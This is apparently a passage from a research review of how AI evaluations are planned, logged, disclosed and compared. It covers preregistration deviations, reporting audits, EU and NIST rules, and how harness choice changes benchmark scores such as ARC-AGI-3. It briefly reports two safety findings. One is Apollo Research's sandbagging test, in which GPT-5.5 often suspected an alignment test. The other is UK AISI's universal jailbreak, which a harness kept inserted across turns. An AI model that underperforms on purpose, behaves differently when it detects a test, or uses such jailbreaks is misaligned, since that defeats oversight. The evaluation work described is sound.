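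Recalculation can also show that a deviation did little harm. In *Scientific Agents*, Kassis (2026) tested whether long instructions written for a profession, such as a guide for bioinformaticians, help a model answer science questions. One of the seven deviations Kassis lists is that retries went beyond the original rule because the provider returned many errors. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, the matching instructions raised accuracy by 0.8 points over 1,193 questions. On the 820 questions that succeeded at the first attempt in every condition, the gain was 0.24 points, so the extra retries did not create or hide a large benefit.

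In another deviation from the plan, Kassis fixed two faults in how the scoring software read answers to 60 bioinformatics problems. Kassis found that the instructions lowered the success rate by 10.0 points with the corrected scorer and by 9.4 points with the original. The conclusion that the instructions do not improve accuracy by default is the same with either scorer.

The effects of some deviations are harder to recalculate. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited academic papers to find out how far the AI models tested in them lag behind the best available ones. They planned to use gpt-5.4-mini to decide which papers to include and extract information from them, but replaced it with a DeepSeek model that cost about 7% as much per token. Because the DeepSeek model processed all 112,303 candidate papers, the replacement could affect every result. They compared its output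 with that of other models and with human coding of a sample, which tests its quality but doesn't show what gpt-5.4-mini would have found.

Gringras and Salahshoor also left out a registered test that bears on their main claim. The median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind the frontier on Epoch AI's capability index. The planned test would have replaced the frontier with the best model available at no more than ten times the price of the cheapest base model, but they lacked the historical prices to run it. It is therefore unclear how much of the gap would remain if they compared the papers only with models researchers could more easily afford.

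### What a date can prove

Readers need dates for both the plan and the runs to judge whether the plan came before the results. The four studies differ in the evidence they offer on this.

| Study | Where the plan was | Evidence for the order of events | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| *IatroBench* | OSF | Registration before the main run | The registration date does not cover the pilot, which supplied 69% of Claude's scores |
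| Gringras and Salahshoor | OSF | Registration before the preprint appeared | Whether the plan came before the analysis |
| Kassis | A file on a local computer | File date about 35 minutes before the first main run; first commit the next morning | Whether the file date is genuine |
| Zhang and colleagues | Internal records | Protocols fixed on 30 June and 14 July | When the runs took place, because the final records lack reliable timestamps |

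The file with Kassis's plan is dated 14:20 on 4 September 2026. A file date normally shows when someone last saved the file, so if this one is genuine, nobody edited the plan after the runs began. But anyone with access to the computer can set the date to any value with a single command.

The commit that stored the plan in a version-control system came the next morning, after the main runs, so even a trustworthy commit date would not show that the plan came before the results. Kassis acknowledges this and describes the file as a prospective plan, not an external registration. Kassis is affiliated with K-Dense, which wrote the instructions, and the results count against them. This is some reason to trust the account, because a researcher who backdated a plan would more likely have done so for a favourable result.

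Zhang and colleagues' records leave a similar question about how they handled the missing trial. They state that they set the rule for it on 18 July, after the runs had stopped but before they looked at the differences between conditions. The claim is plausible, and calculating both possible outcomes leaves little room for manipulation. But readers have only the researchers' word for what they had seen by that date.

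A registry date helps only if it precedes the analysis. Gringras and Salahshoor state that they registered their study before they posted the preprint, but this could be true even if they wrote the plan after the analysis. A reader can narrow this down by comparing the OSF date with the date of the capability scores used in the analysis, a snapshot from April 2026, and with the date of the first public version, 5 May.

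An outside registry supplies a date that is hard to fake and keeps the evaluator from quietly editing the plan. ClinicalTrials.gov, for example, keeps earlier versions of an entry, so readers can see whether investigators replaced an outcome measure during a trial. A registered study also stays visible if the evaluator never reports it, so outsiders can count abandoned studies. If the plan contains dangerous material, the evaluator can register only a hash of the plan and show the text to an auditor later.

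Even with a registry, readers would have to rely on Kassis's own log to know when Kassis first ran the test, because the model was already public.

### Comparing plans with papers by software

Cummins and colleagues cite eleven studies that found researchers often deviated from their registrations. Some of these studies also found that papers frequently did not report the deviations. In a survey of reviewers for medical journals, only 34.3% had looked at information in a trial registry in the previous two years. Cummins and colleagues blame the work involved in checking, and suggest that some authors miss their own deviations for the same reason.

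Their program, RegCheck, is meant to make the comparison quick enough to become routine. It works as follows:

1. The user supplies the plan and the paper. The plan can be a file or an entry on OSF or ClinicalTrials.gov.
2. The user lists the points to compare, such as the sample size or the main outcome.
3. The software splits the documents into passages, turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the passages closest to each point.
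4. A language model reads those passages and judges whether the plan and the paper agree on that point.

The report quotes the passages word for word, so the user can check each judgement without searching both documents. A sceptical user can stop after the third step and make the judgements themselves.

Cummins and colleagues give several reasons not to simply ask a chatbot to compare two uploaded files. Small differences in the prompt can change the answer. In one study they cite, adding or removing a colon in the required output format changed a model's accuracy on a classification task by up to 76 percentage points. If a chatbot judges all items in one reply, a mistake about the hypotheses can affect its conclusions about the statistics. Confidentiality is another concern because reviewers often handle unpublished manuscripts, and RegCheck can run entirely on the user's own computer.

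Cummins and colleagues described their evaluation of the program as ongoing in July 2026. Their worked example, a hypothetical clinical trial, shows how the program works but not how often it misses a deviation. Misses are more serious than false alarms because a user can dismiss a false alarm by reading the quotes, but if the software retrieves the wrong passages, the user may see two quotes that agree and stop checking.

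The program also depends on what the user asks and how precise the plan is. A list of points designed for clinical trials would omit the system prompt and the serving route. Cummins and colleagues note that many registrations are too vague to deviate from. An evaluator who planned to "test the model with suitable prompts" could use any prompt without contradicting the plan.

A careful user of such a program could have found the system prompt added in IatroBench, since the plan called for bare prompts and the paper lists the system prompt among its settings. But software that compares only the plan and the paper cannot find a deviation that appears in neither.

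### Finding undeclared deviations in logs and code

An auditor with the logs can begin by counting results and attempts. A plan for 800 trials should lead to 800 final results, and every extra attempt should have an error that the plan accepts as a reason for a retry. Kassis's bioinformatics test had 420 final results, with complete transcripts saved locally for 393 of them. Kassis later recovered 27 more transcripts from cloud storage. Nineteen matched the final results in text, token count and number of turns. Kassis treated the other eight as separate attempts and excluded them from the analysis.

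The results file has one entry per run, so only the transcripts show the additional attempts. Kassis had declared that the software restarted runs that hung or were interrupted, but later attempts may have overwritten earlier ones, so nobody can reconstruct the total number of attempts.

Logs can also show that a requested setting had no effect. Kassis planned to test whether the instructions could replace a model's own reasoning, which required runs with reasoning switched off. The provider rejected that setting, so Kassis requested "minimal" reasoning instead. The usage records show reasoning tokens in 536 of 586 SuperGPQA requests, so Kassis drew no conclusion about replacing reasoning. If Kassis had logged only the requests, Kassis could have reported those runs as tests without reasoning.

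Identifiers need the same scrutiny. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the trial identifiers omitted the token limit, so the missing trial had the same identifier as a completed trial at the higher limit. A program that searched by identifier alone would have found the completed trial's outcome and reported nothing missing. They amended their protocol to match trials on both identifier and token limit.

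For IatroBench, Gringras measured how well Claude's scores agreed with the other scorer's. Early versions of the preprint paired scores that the two had given to different responses, which produced kappas of 0.045 and 0.066. After Gringras paired the scores by response, kappa was 0.014. Agreement was close to chance in every version, so the conclusion did not change. If each score had included a hash of its response, a program could have rejected the mismatched pairs.

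The released score file also contained substitutes for five GPT-5.2 pilot records. The substitutes came from a separate scoring session with a shortened rubric, and three of the response texts had been edited. Gringras used the original records for the published analyses and disclosed the substitution, but anyone who recalculated the results from the released file would have used different data.

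A version-control system records each change to the scorer, prompts and resource limits, and when it was made. If every log includes the version of the code that produced it, an auditor can list the changes made after the first trial and check whether each has a deviation entry. In the invented example, the history would show that the time limit rose from three hours to five after 320 trials, even if the engineer had never written the change down.

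These checks work only if the logs contain the relevant details. In one part of their study, Zhang and colleagues told the planning agent not to edit files but gave it command-line access. It ran 1,817 commands at the lower token limit. The logs do not include the text of the commands, so nobody can check whether the agent followed the instruction. The archive also lacks part of the code for one workflow, so readers can recalculate the statistics but cannot repeat the runs.

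The evaluator usually controls the logs and can delete an embarrassing run. Kassis released the instructions but not the evaluation code, the outputs or the transcripts, so outsiders must rely on Kassis's own audit. A provider's billing records are harder for the evaluator to alter. If an evaluator paid for far more tokens than the logs contain, an auditor has reason to ask whether runs are missing.

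## What published reports disclose and what rules ask for

Most people who use a score never see the evaluator's logs, code or bills. They can check the run only against what the evaluator published in a paper, a leaderboard entry or a company's release report. Four audits from 2026 measured how much evaluators usually publish.

### What the papers behind well-known tests omit

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, describe trying to choose between two published SWE-bench Verified scores that differed by about ten points, although both reports named the same model. They spent an afternoon with the reports and the benchmark's code and still could not decide which score to cite. The reports had used different harnesses, and the official harness had since been released under a new label.

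They then audited the papers that introduced twelve well-known tests, eight for agents and four older ones such as MMLU. They scored each paper 0 (absent), 0.5 (partial) or 1 (disclosed) on five fields and averaged the scores for the fields that applied. The harness field did not apply to the older tests.

| Field | Eight agent tests | Four older tests |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the test: version, subset, scorer | 0.56 | 1.00 |
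| Harness: prompt, tools, stopping rule, software environment | 0.44 | – |
| Inference settings: model, sampling, attempts, date | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failures counted by type | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Mean score | 0.38 | 0.66 |

No agent paper gave the cost of running the models or identified its software environment by a hash of the contents. Several named a container by a label, which maintainers can later attach to different contents.

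The harness field, which only the agent papers have, raises their mean. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest the opposite, but in their own scores the field averages 0.44, above the overall mean, and the agent papers would average 0.36 without it. The agent papers' lower mean comes from their scores for cost, failure counts and the identity of the test.

One auditor did the scoring in a single pass, and some decisions were inconsistent. The SWE-bench paper lost half a point on inference settings because it did not name the software that ran its open model, but the AgentBench paper got full marks with the same omission. The paper on MBPP, a programming test, got full marks for cost because it reported the computation used for training, but the SWE-bench paper also reported this and got zero. If MBPP also got zero, the mean for the older tests would fall to 0.59. For two agent tests, the auditor had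 only the abstract and the code repository. Correcting these problems would not close the gap, but with only twelve scores from one person, a few corrections can shift the means.

The choice of papers limits the audit more than the scoring does. The audit covers twelve papers that introduced tests, so its figures cannot be read as an average for the field. Such papers are often years older than the results people now quote from those tests, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi expect later reports on SWE-bench to include more detail about harnesses.

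In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) compared the documentation of eight cybersecurity tests with their released code. They checked nine settings per test, including the prompt template, the output limit, the rule for finding the answer and the treatment of unreadable answers. Of the 72 settings, 36 were missing from the documentation, 8 conflicted with the released material and 28 matched. A reader with only the documentation lacks a reliable value for 44 settings, or 61%. None of the eight tests documented its stop sequences, the strings that tell the software to end a reply.

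They also ran ten models to see what such settings can do to a score:

- The paper on CyberMetric specifies a temperature of 1.0, but the released script sets none and in effect runs at temperature 0. For the model Primus-Merged, the two versions gave scores 40 points apart, and 274 of the 500 questions changed between right and wrong.
- SecEval allows five output tokens. The service that hosted GPT-5.4 rejects limits below 16, so every request failed, and the scorer found a few correct letters by accident in the error messages. The model's score was 0.3%. With a limit of 16 it was 81.4%.
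- On one task in CTI-Bench, Gemma-4 gave two readable answers to 1,000 questions, and both were right. The benchmark leaves unreadable answers out of the total, which gives a score of 100%. Counting every question gives 0.2%.

These are extreme cases, and the first two each affected one of the ten models. The 61% figure also overstates how much information a careful reader lacks. The AthenaBench paper omits a constant, but a released configuration file contains it. The SECURE paper gives a temperature, and Berriche and colleagues count this as a contradiction even though nobody released code to run the models, so there is no second value. They chose cybersecurity partly because its failures are easy to detect, so the share may differ in other fields. Their experiments still show that an evaluator who has to guess one missing setting can get a meaningless score without noticing.

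### What reaches the shared databases

The other two audits examined results instead of papers. In Every Eval Ever, 98% of rows do not name the serving platform, but a few large sources dominate that figure. Batzner and colleagues therefore also averaged over the 31 reporting formats, weighting each equally. By that measure, 27% of rows name the platform, 23% give the temperature, and 23% give the output limit. All rows name the model, and 96% link to the source of the test. A typical format thus reports somewhat more than a typical row, but both usually identify the model and the test and include little about how the test was run.

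*Evaluation Cards* combines this database with descriptions of tests and models, and shows what is missing from each result. It covers 5,816 models, 635 tests and 101,843 results (101,955 elsewhere in the paper). The researchers checked 50,461 combinations of model, test and metric for the settings needed to rerun the test. For an ordinary test they required only the temperature and the output limit, yet 96.5% of the combinations lacked at least one required setting. The temperature was missing from 93.9% and the output limit from 95.6%.

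Agent tests need three more fields, which cover the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. The plan and the limits were missing from every agent result. The median test also had only 10.7% of the documentation that the researchers look for. For 98.2% of model-test pairs, only one party had reported a result, so nobody could check it against another party's.

These numbers come largely from the same database as Batzner and colleagues' finding, so they do not confirm it independently. They also cover only what reaches that database, which can be less than evaluators published. A temperature may be missing because a program copied the results table and missed the appendix that stated it, or because a hosted model does not let users choose one. But the standard is very low, since a result that gives both settings passes even if nobody recorded the provider, the random seed or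 the hardware.

### Plans and deviations in Evaluation Cards

The framework is based on a preregistered review of 52 papers and policy documents, from which two reviewers extracted 730 recommendations. The resulting checklist covers plans in more detail than any of the audits does. It includes two registrations, one before anyone builds the test and one before anyone runs it. In the second, evaluators commit to hypotheses, methods and decision rules, and state which deviations they will allow.

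After the run, they record the settings they actually used and keep complete logs, including failures and retries. They list each deviation with its time and justification, describe any change to the test or prompts during the run, and explain how it affects comparisons.

The public platform does not collect most of this. The researchers included only items likely to appear in published material, because they expected evaluators not to fill in long forms. Plans, pilots and changes during a run stay in preregistration systems, which the platform can link to. The field for that link was empty for all 635 tests. Some of those tests may still have had plans, since the database comes mostly from copied results and somebody would have to add the link. Even a record with every setting filled in describes only the executed protocol, so a reader of the platform cannot tell whether a run followed its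 plan or abandoned it halfway.

### Developers' own reports

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes test results in an announcement and in a system card, a longer document about the model's abilities, risks and safeguards. These are often the first scores anyone sees, but their records in the databases look incomplete. *Evaluation Cards* has results from both the developer and an outside party for 180 pairs of model and test. The outside parties' records contain on average 16.6% of the basic settings needed to rerun the test, and the developers' records contain 0.0%.

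Despite that zero, developers do publish some settings, as three release documents from early 2025 show. In the GPT-4.1 announcement, OpenAI said that it had left out 23 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the same number as for o3, and that its score of 54.6% would be 52.1% if those tasks counted as failures. If they all counted as successes, the score would be 56.7%. Anthropic named the 11 tasks missing from its Claude 3.7 Sonnet results and gave two scores on the rest, 63.7% and 70.3%. For the higher score, it generated several solutions per task and used a scoring model to choose among them.

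In its notes on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google gave the model identifier, said that the tests used default sampling settings, and separated single-attempt results from those that used several attempts. It also said that the scores for other companies' models came from those companies' own reports.

Such notes cover dropped tasks and main settings, at least for the most prominent tests. They do not show which tests the company had planned to run, or whether it changed anything after seeing early results. Without a list of planned tests, nobody outside the company can tell how it chose the tests in its results table.

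The choice of which tests to publish can matter even if every published number is correct. Suppose a new model is exactly as good as the old one, and the difference in their scores varies by chance from test to test, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the company runs 40 tests and publishes the 10 with the largest gains, those 10 will show an average improvement of about 2.5 points. Stating that it ran 40 tests and reported 10 would let readers discount the gain without revealing anything about the model.

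### What is duty and what is advice

The European Union's AI Act requires some disclosure, but mostly to the regulator. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose AI models have had to keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. Providers of models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above a certain amount of training computation, must also evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and describe the evaluation strategy in detail in their documentation, including its criteria, metrics and results.

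The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, and Meta declined. Providers that do not sign are still bound by the Act and must show in other ways that they comply.

Under the Code's chapter on safety and security, signatories send the AI Office a model report when they bring a model with systemic risk to market. For each relevant evaluation, they describe how they ran it, which tasks it contained, how they scored it and how they elicited the model's abilities. They also include at least five samples of inputs and outputs, chosen at random so that developers can't pick flattering ones. The evaluations must be reproducible, and signatories can support this by giving the AI Office data, code and a description of the computing environment.

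The public gets much less information. Signatories publish a summary of the model report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards. EU officials may therefore be able to check how a company obtained a score when its customers cannot. The listed items describe what the developer did, so a developer could supply all of them without showing what it had planned.

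In the United States, the main document on this subject is NIST AI 800-2, a draft set of voluntary practices. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public draft on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. No final version seems to have appeared by early December. The practices, which NIST describes as preliminary, cover setting objectives and choosing tests, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that evaluators should begin by documenting what they want to measure and how they will use the results.

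According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft advises evaluators to document their protocol settings, share evaluation details and data, and qualify their claims. The draft also suggests that they consider publishing results for each item alongside the total, and it lists releasing transcripts (the full record of what a model wrote and did) as an emerging practice.

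The Princeton group wanted NIST to go further. After testing 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, it recommends requiring repeated trials instead of leaving them optional. An agent with a mean score of 70% may always fail the same tasks or may fail unpredictably, and readers can tell which only from the results of each trial. The group also considers transcripts indispensable for judging safety. By reading them, it found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in a customer-service test, which it could not have learned from the final scores.

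On 24 November, NIST published *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft on a different kind of evaluation, with comments open until 22 February. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US administration's current term for AI, and uplift is the help that a model gives people beyond what they could already do. The International Network's guidance of July 2026 refers evaluators of agents to AI 800-2. That guidance and OpenAI's playbook for third-party evaluations are also advice, so laboratories are not required to follow any of these documents.

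### Reasons for withholding detail

Test security is the best reason to withhold information. A model may have seen published questions in training, and its score is then a poor measure of its ability. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions. Scale AI, which supplies data and tests for AI, developed it with CAISSI, the renamed NIST centre behind AI 800-2. Max Fenkell of Scale argued that a test can be trusted only if models have never seen it, so Scale withholds the data. Publishing questions about dangerous chemistry could also help people who want to cause harm.

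NIST is applying the same principle more widely in its AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models on data that others do not have (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, participation is voluntary, the programme will grow in four phases, and NIST warned against reading too much into early results from a small number of tasks.

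Outsiders cannot find mistakes in a secret test because they cannot see the questions. Berriche and colleagues looked for wrong answer keys by flagging questions on which most models disagreed with the key. An automated checker with access to a search engine examined 998 of them and confirmed 238 errors. The flagged questions were the most suspicious ones, so 238 out of 998 isn't an error rate for whole tests. The owner of a secret test has to pay for such checks or arrange for an outsider to do them in confidence.

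Evaluators also sometimes withhold more than security requires. Security justifies withholding the questions, the answers and any transcript that would reveal them, but not the temperature, the number of trials, the provider, the token budget or the number of tasks that failed to run. Berriche and colleagues send their scores and settings to Every Eval Ever and withhold the questions. An evaluator can add a hash of each item so two laboratories with access to the same secret test can confirm they used the same questions.

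Trade secrets are a weaker argument for leaving out most of the missing fields. A competitor gains almost nothing from an output limit, and outside testers who use a company's public service publish such settings more often than the company does. The argument is stronger for a harness, which may have taken months to build and whose prompts could help competitors. In that case, the developer can state that it used its own harness, give the version and a hash of the prompts, and publish a second score with a public harness. The second score costs money, but it gives outsiders a result they can try to reproduce.

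Cost is an obstacle to repeating runs. Moghadasi and Ghaderi put the cost of some complete agent tests at thousands of dollars per model, and Batzner and colleagues conservatively estimate that repeating the runs in their database would cost hundreds of thousands. This explains why evaluators sometimes run only part of a test, which is reasonable if they report it. High costs also make disclosure more important, because readers who cannot afford a rerun must rely on what evaluators report.

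Recording the settings takes little code. Moghadasi and Ghaderi wrote patches of about 30 lines that make two agent harnesses save the settings to a file at the end of each run. They found omissions but no false statements in the twelve papers, and concluded that automatic records would help more than stricter peer review.

Their conclusion holds for forgotten settings but not for discarded runs, because even a complete file for the published run doesn't record them. Their checking program verifies only the format, so it accepts a temperature of 999. Someone still has to compare the published results with a plan or with the full set of logs.

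### Assessors inside the companies

Outsiders with access to a company's systems could make that comparison without publishing the logs. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff members had received access similar to employees'. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

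OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Such assessors could fill some of the gaps that the audits found. An assessor with access to internal logs can compare the tests a company ran with those in its system card. They can also see whether staff changed a time limit after the first results or reran only the failures. How much they check will depend on their scope, and tests outside it may stay opaque.

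Redacting the text of a prompt prevents readers from repeating the run, but the assessor can still tell them that the prompt stayed the same throughout. Redacting the number of discarded tests does more harm, because readers most need an insider to tell them that number. A company and its assessor could therefore agree in advance on facts that the company may never redact, such as how many evaluations it planned, ran and reported, and how many deviations the assessor found. The assessor could also mark each redaction and state what type of information it hides, such as a prompt, a customer's data or a result.

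Publication delays matter most around a release. Customers and officials often decide within weeks whether to use or restrict a new model, so an accurate, critical report that appears two months later may come too late to affect their decisions. Printing the date the assessor finished the report beside the publication date would at least show how long the company had asked the assessor to wait.

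## Comparing scores across laboratories

Two laboratories can disclose every setting and still publish scores that should not be compared, because they ran their evaluations to answer different questions. In its May 2026 guidance for outside testers, OpenAI distinguishes three kinds of claim an evaluation can support and recommends a different setup for each.

| Claim | Tasks and scoring | Harness | Budget |
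|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest performance: a system can do tasks of a certain kind | Suited to the ability in question | The strongest credible one for that system | What a capable user would reasonably spend |
| Controlled comparison: A beats B under a shared setup | The same for both | The same for both, or a fixed set of harnesses chosen beforehand | The same for both |
| Safeguard strength: a system's protections withstand an attack | Suited to the misuse in question | The one that gives the attacker the strongest credible attack | What such an attacker could spend |

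Two laboratories need to match everything except the model only in a controlled comparison. When the claim is about strongest performance, each system can have its own harness, but the tasks and scoring must still match for the results to be comparable. OpenAI asks evaluators to label these results as comparisons of systems. Comparing safeguards requires the same attack effort. OpenAI leaves open how to test a model's tendency towards misaligned behaviour, because a harness that supports longer work may also change the behaviour evaluators are looking for.

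### Effort by testers and attackers

A score meant to show a model's strongest performance depends on how hard the evaluator tried to elicit it. GPT-5.5 does better on OpenAI's cyber ranges (practice environments for computer attacks) when the harness uses compaction, which condenses the earlier part of a long session so that the model keeps the information it needs. A laboratory whose harness lacked compaction would underestimate GPT-5.5, and might not underestimate a rival model by the same amount.

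Token budgets have a similar effect. OpenAI cites a cyber range evaluation in which UK AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. The result at 100 million tokens is therefore a lower bound on what the models can do, and a laboratory that stopped at 10 million would have published a lower score. If one laboratory tested model A with 100 million tokens and another tested model B with 10 million, A's lead could come entirely from the larger budget.

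When success is easy to check, an attacker can simply keep trying, so OpenAI recommends reporting the expected cost per success as well as the success rate. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the expected cost is

cost per success = c / p

Suppose one laboratory gives an agent $40 per attempt and it succeeds 5% of the time, while another gives it $400 per attempt and it succeeds 30% of the time. The first setup costs $800 per success and the second about $1,333, so the laboratory with the lower score has found the cheaper attack.

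Evaluators also need evidence that the model was trying to do well. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 in a setting where the model understood that high scores might lead to unlearning (training that removes an ability) or block its release. It still answered almost every question correctly. But in 52% of these samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the control samples. The scores give little sign of deliberate underperformance, though a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it.

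The result of a safeguard test depends on the attacker's skill as well as the defence. UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single attack pattern that got past its safeguards on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that inserted the pattern into the conversation and kept it there across turns. Testers who only typed prompts by hand could have reported that the same safeguards were much stronger.

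Suppose one laboratory gets harmful answers to 2% of its requests by hand, and another gets them to 30% of its requests from a different model with an automated harness. The second model's safeguards may be no weaker. Using the same attack text on both models would not make the comparison fair either, since an attack that works on one may fail on the other. The two teams need comparable skill, time and budget, and must assume the same kind of attacker. OpenAI also warns that testers with an unrealistically large budget can overstate the danger.

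### One harness for every model, or the best for each

*"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* considers two models that score 62 and 58 on the same agent test. If both ran in the same harness, the gap is evidence about the models, at least in that harness. If each ran in an agent optimised by its developer, the gap is evidence about two complete systems, and the weaker model may have had the better harness. The paper compares this to motor racing, where engines can be compared on a test bench, but lap times depend on the car, driver and tyres together.

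It proposes that evaluators declare a candidate boundary and a condition policy before the run. The candidate boundary separates the parts that belong to the candidate from the parts that belong to the test. The condition policy states whether the evaluator keeps everything outside that boundary fixed or deliberately varies it to see whether the result changes. Any important difference that is neither part of the candidate nor a planned variation is a confounder. For example, a better memory system in one harness spoils a comparison of models, but it is part of what people want to compare when the candidates are agents.

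The argument for a shared harness is that readers can attribute a difference in scores to the model. The Center for AI Safety runs every model on SWE-Bench Pro through Terminus-2, a harness with a command line and no specialised tools. OpenAI praises METR for a similar policy of using a small set of reusable harnesses for all the models in a batch of estimates. Epoch AI warns that customising the harness for each model risks hill-climbing, which inflates scores just as tuning a prompt on the final test items does.

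Even a shared harness suits some models better than others. OpenAI's strict mode for tool calls makes the evaluator mark every input field as required, and Google's Gemini accepts only part of a common standard for describing tools, so an evaluator may have to describe the same tools differently to each model. Harnesses also differ in how they present past actions and what they drop when the history gets too long, and a model may have learned to work with one arrangement and not another.

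OpenAI favours its own product when it suggests Codex CLI, the command-line version of Codex, as a possible common harness for comparing coding agents from different companies. The code is open, so anyone can inspect the loop, but OpenAI deploys its own models in Codex and trains them to work with its features. OpenAI also asks evaluators to run its models in Codex at least once, which is easier to defend because customers use them that way. For comparisons with rivals, the guidance offers a better option, a fixed set of harnesses, which could include each developer's own and one that no developer built.

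The effect of the harness has been measured best on programming tasks. Epoch AI found that changing the harness moved SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, and it calls the harness the biggest single influence on performance. These are the largest gaps it found, so two competent harnesses will usually differ by less. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends SWE-bench Pro instead because the older test is increasingly contaminated, and Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "flawed". Epoch AI also significantly upgraded its harness for the test in February 2026, so even within one laboratory's results a reader can mistake the effect of the upgrade for progress in the models.

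Settings matter less on simple question-and-answer tests, but they still matter. The Decoder reports that evaluation frameworks use different prompts and default temperatures for GPQA Diamond. The default temperature is 0.0 in EleutherAI's framework, 0.5 in OpenAI's simple-evals and 1.0 in OpenAI's gpt-oss code. One model's score ranged from 74% to 80% depending on the configuration. If each figure came from one run, with a standard error of about 3 points, chance could account for much of the six-point range. The harness effects on SWE-bench Verified are harder to attribute to chance.

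### GPT-6 Astra and ARC-AGI-3

The largest recent harness effects come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with a human baseline. The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that runs the test, does not publish most of the games and uses a "semi-private" set for its official results.

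In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to interpret the game afresh each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI reran the public games, this time keeping the reasoning and compacting the history instead of deleting messages. The score on those games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many output tokens.

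OpenAI argued that evaluators should use these settings because it uses them in ChatGPT and Codex. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. Both positions are reasonable, but OpenAI wanted to know what a customer could get from the model, while ARC Prize wanted to know how models differ under one set of rules. Comparing the 38.3% with an official score would be a mistake for either purpose, because that figure comes from the public games.

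By September, ARC Prize was reporting scores from two harnesses. Its Standard harness gives every provider's model the same minimal interface and lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the provider's own features for managing a long session, which for OpenAI are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the semi-private scores for both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

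| Reasoning effort | Standard (%) | Provider Adapter (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 |
| Xhigh | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 |

The harness effect ranges from 36 to 81 points within a single model, so adding a constant to a Standard score does not give the adapter score. Reasoning effort changes the Standard score by as much as 45 points but hardly affects the adapter score. The headline comparison of 62.7% with 99.9% uses each harness's best result, and those came from different effort levels. The best Standard result is 35.9 points below the adapter result at the same effort.

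ARC Prize estimates that runs with the adapter were also about 3.7 times faster overall, and that they used 49% fewer tokens on the combinations of game and effort level that both harnesses solved. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness that let the model write and run code. It treats that result as the combined performance of model and tools, because the people who set the human baseline had no such tools.

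ARC Prize sets out its rules in a public testing policy. The two harnesses "answer different evaluation questions", so it reports them separately and labels each result. It enables extra tools only if the configuration file declares them, and it explains why it omits any reasoning level. It publishes a single run per configuration, not an average, so small differences are uncertain, such as the 1.3 points between high and max effort with the adapter. But the adapter scored higher than the other harness at all six levels, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

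The policy also limits each semi-private run to $10,000, but Astra's twelve runs cost between $17,332 and $49,791 each. A reader who relied on the written limit would underestimate how much was spent to produce a model's score, by a factor of nearly five for the most expensive run.

In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100% on the test. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives its Standard score as 70.3% and includes figures for two rivals. The adapter score below for Claude Fable 5.2, 97.72%, comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, a summary table that does not name the harness. The figure is presumably the adapter score because the model's Standard score is 81.2%.

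| Model | Standard (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

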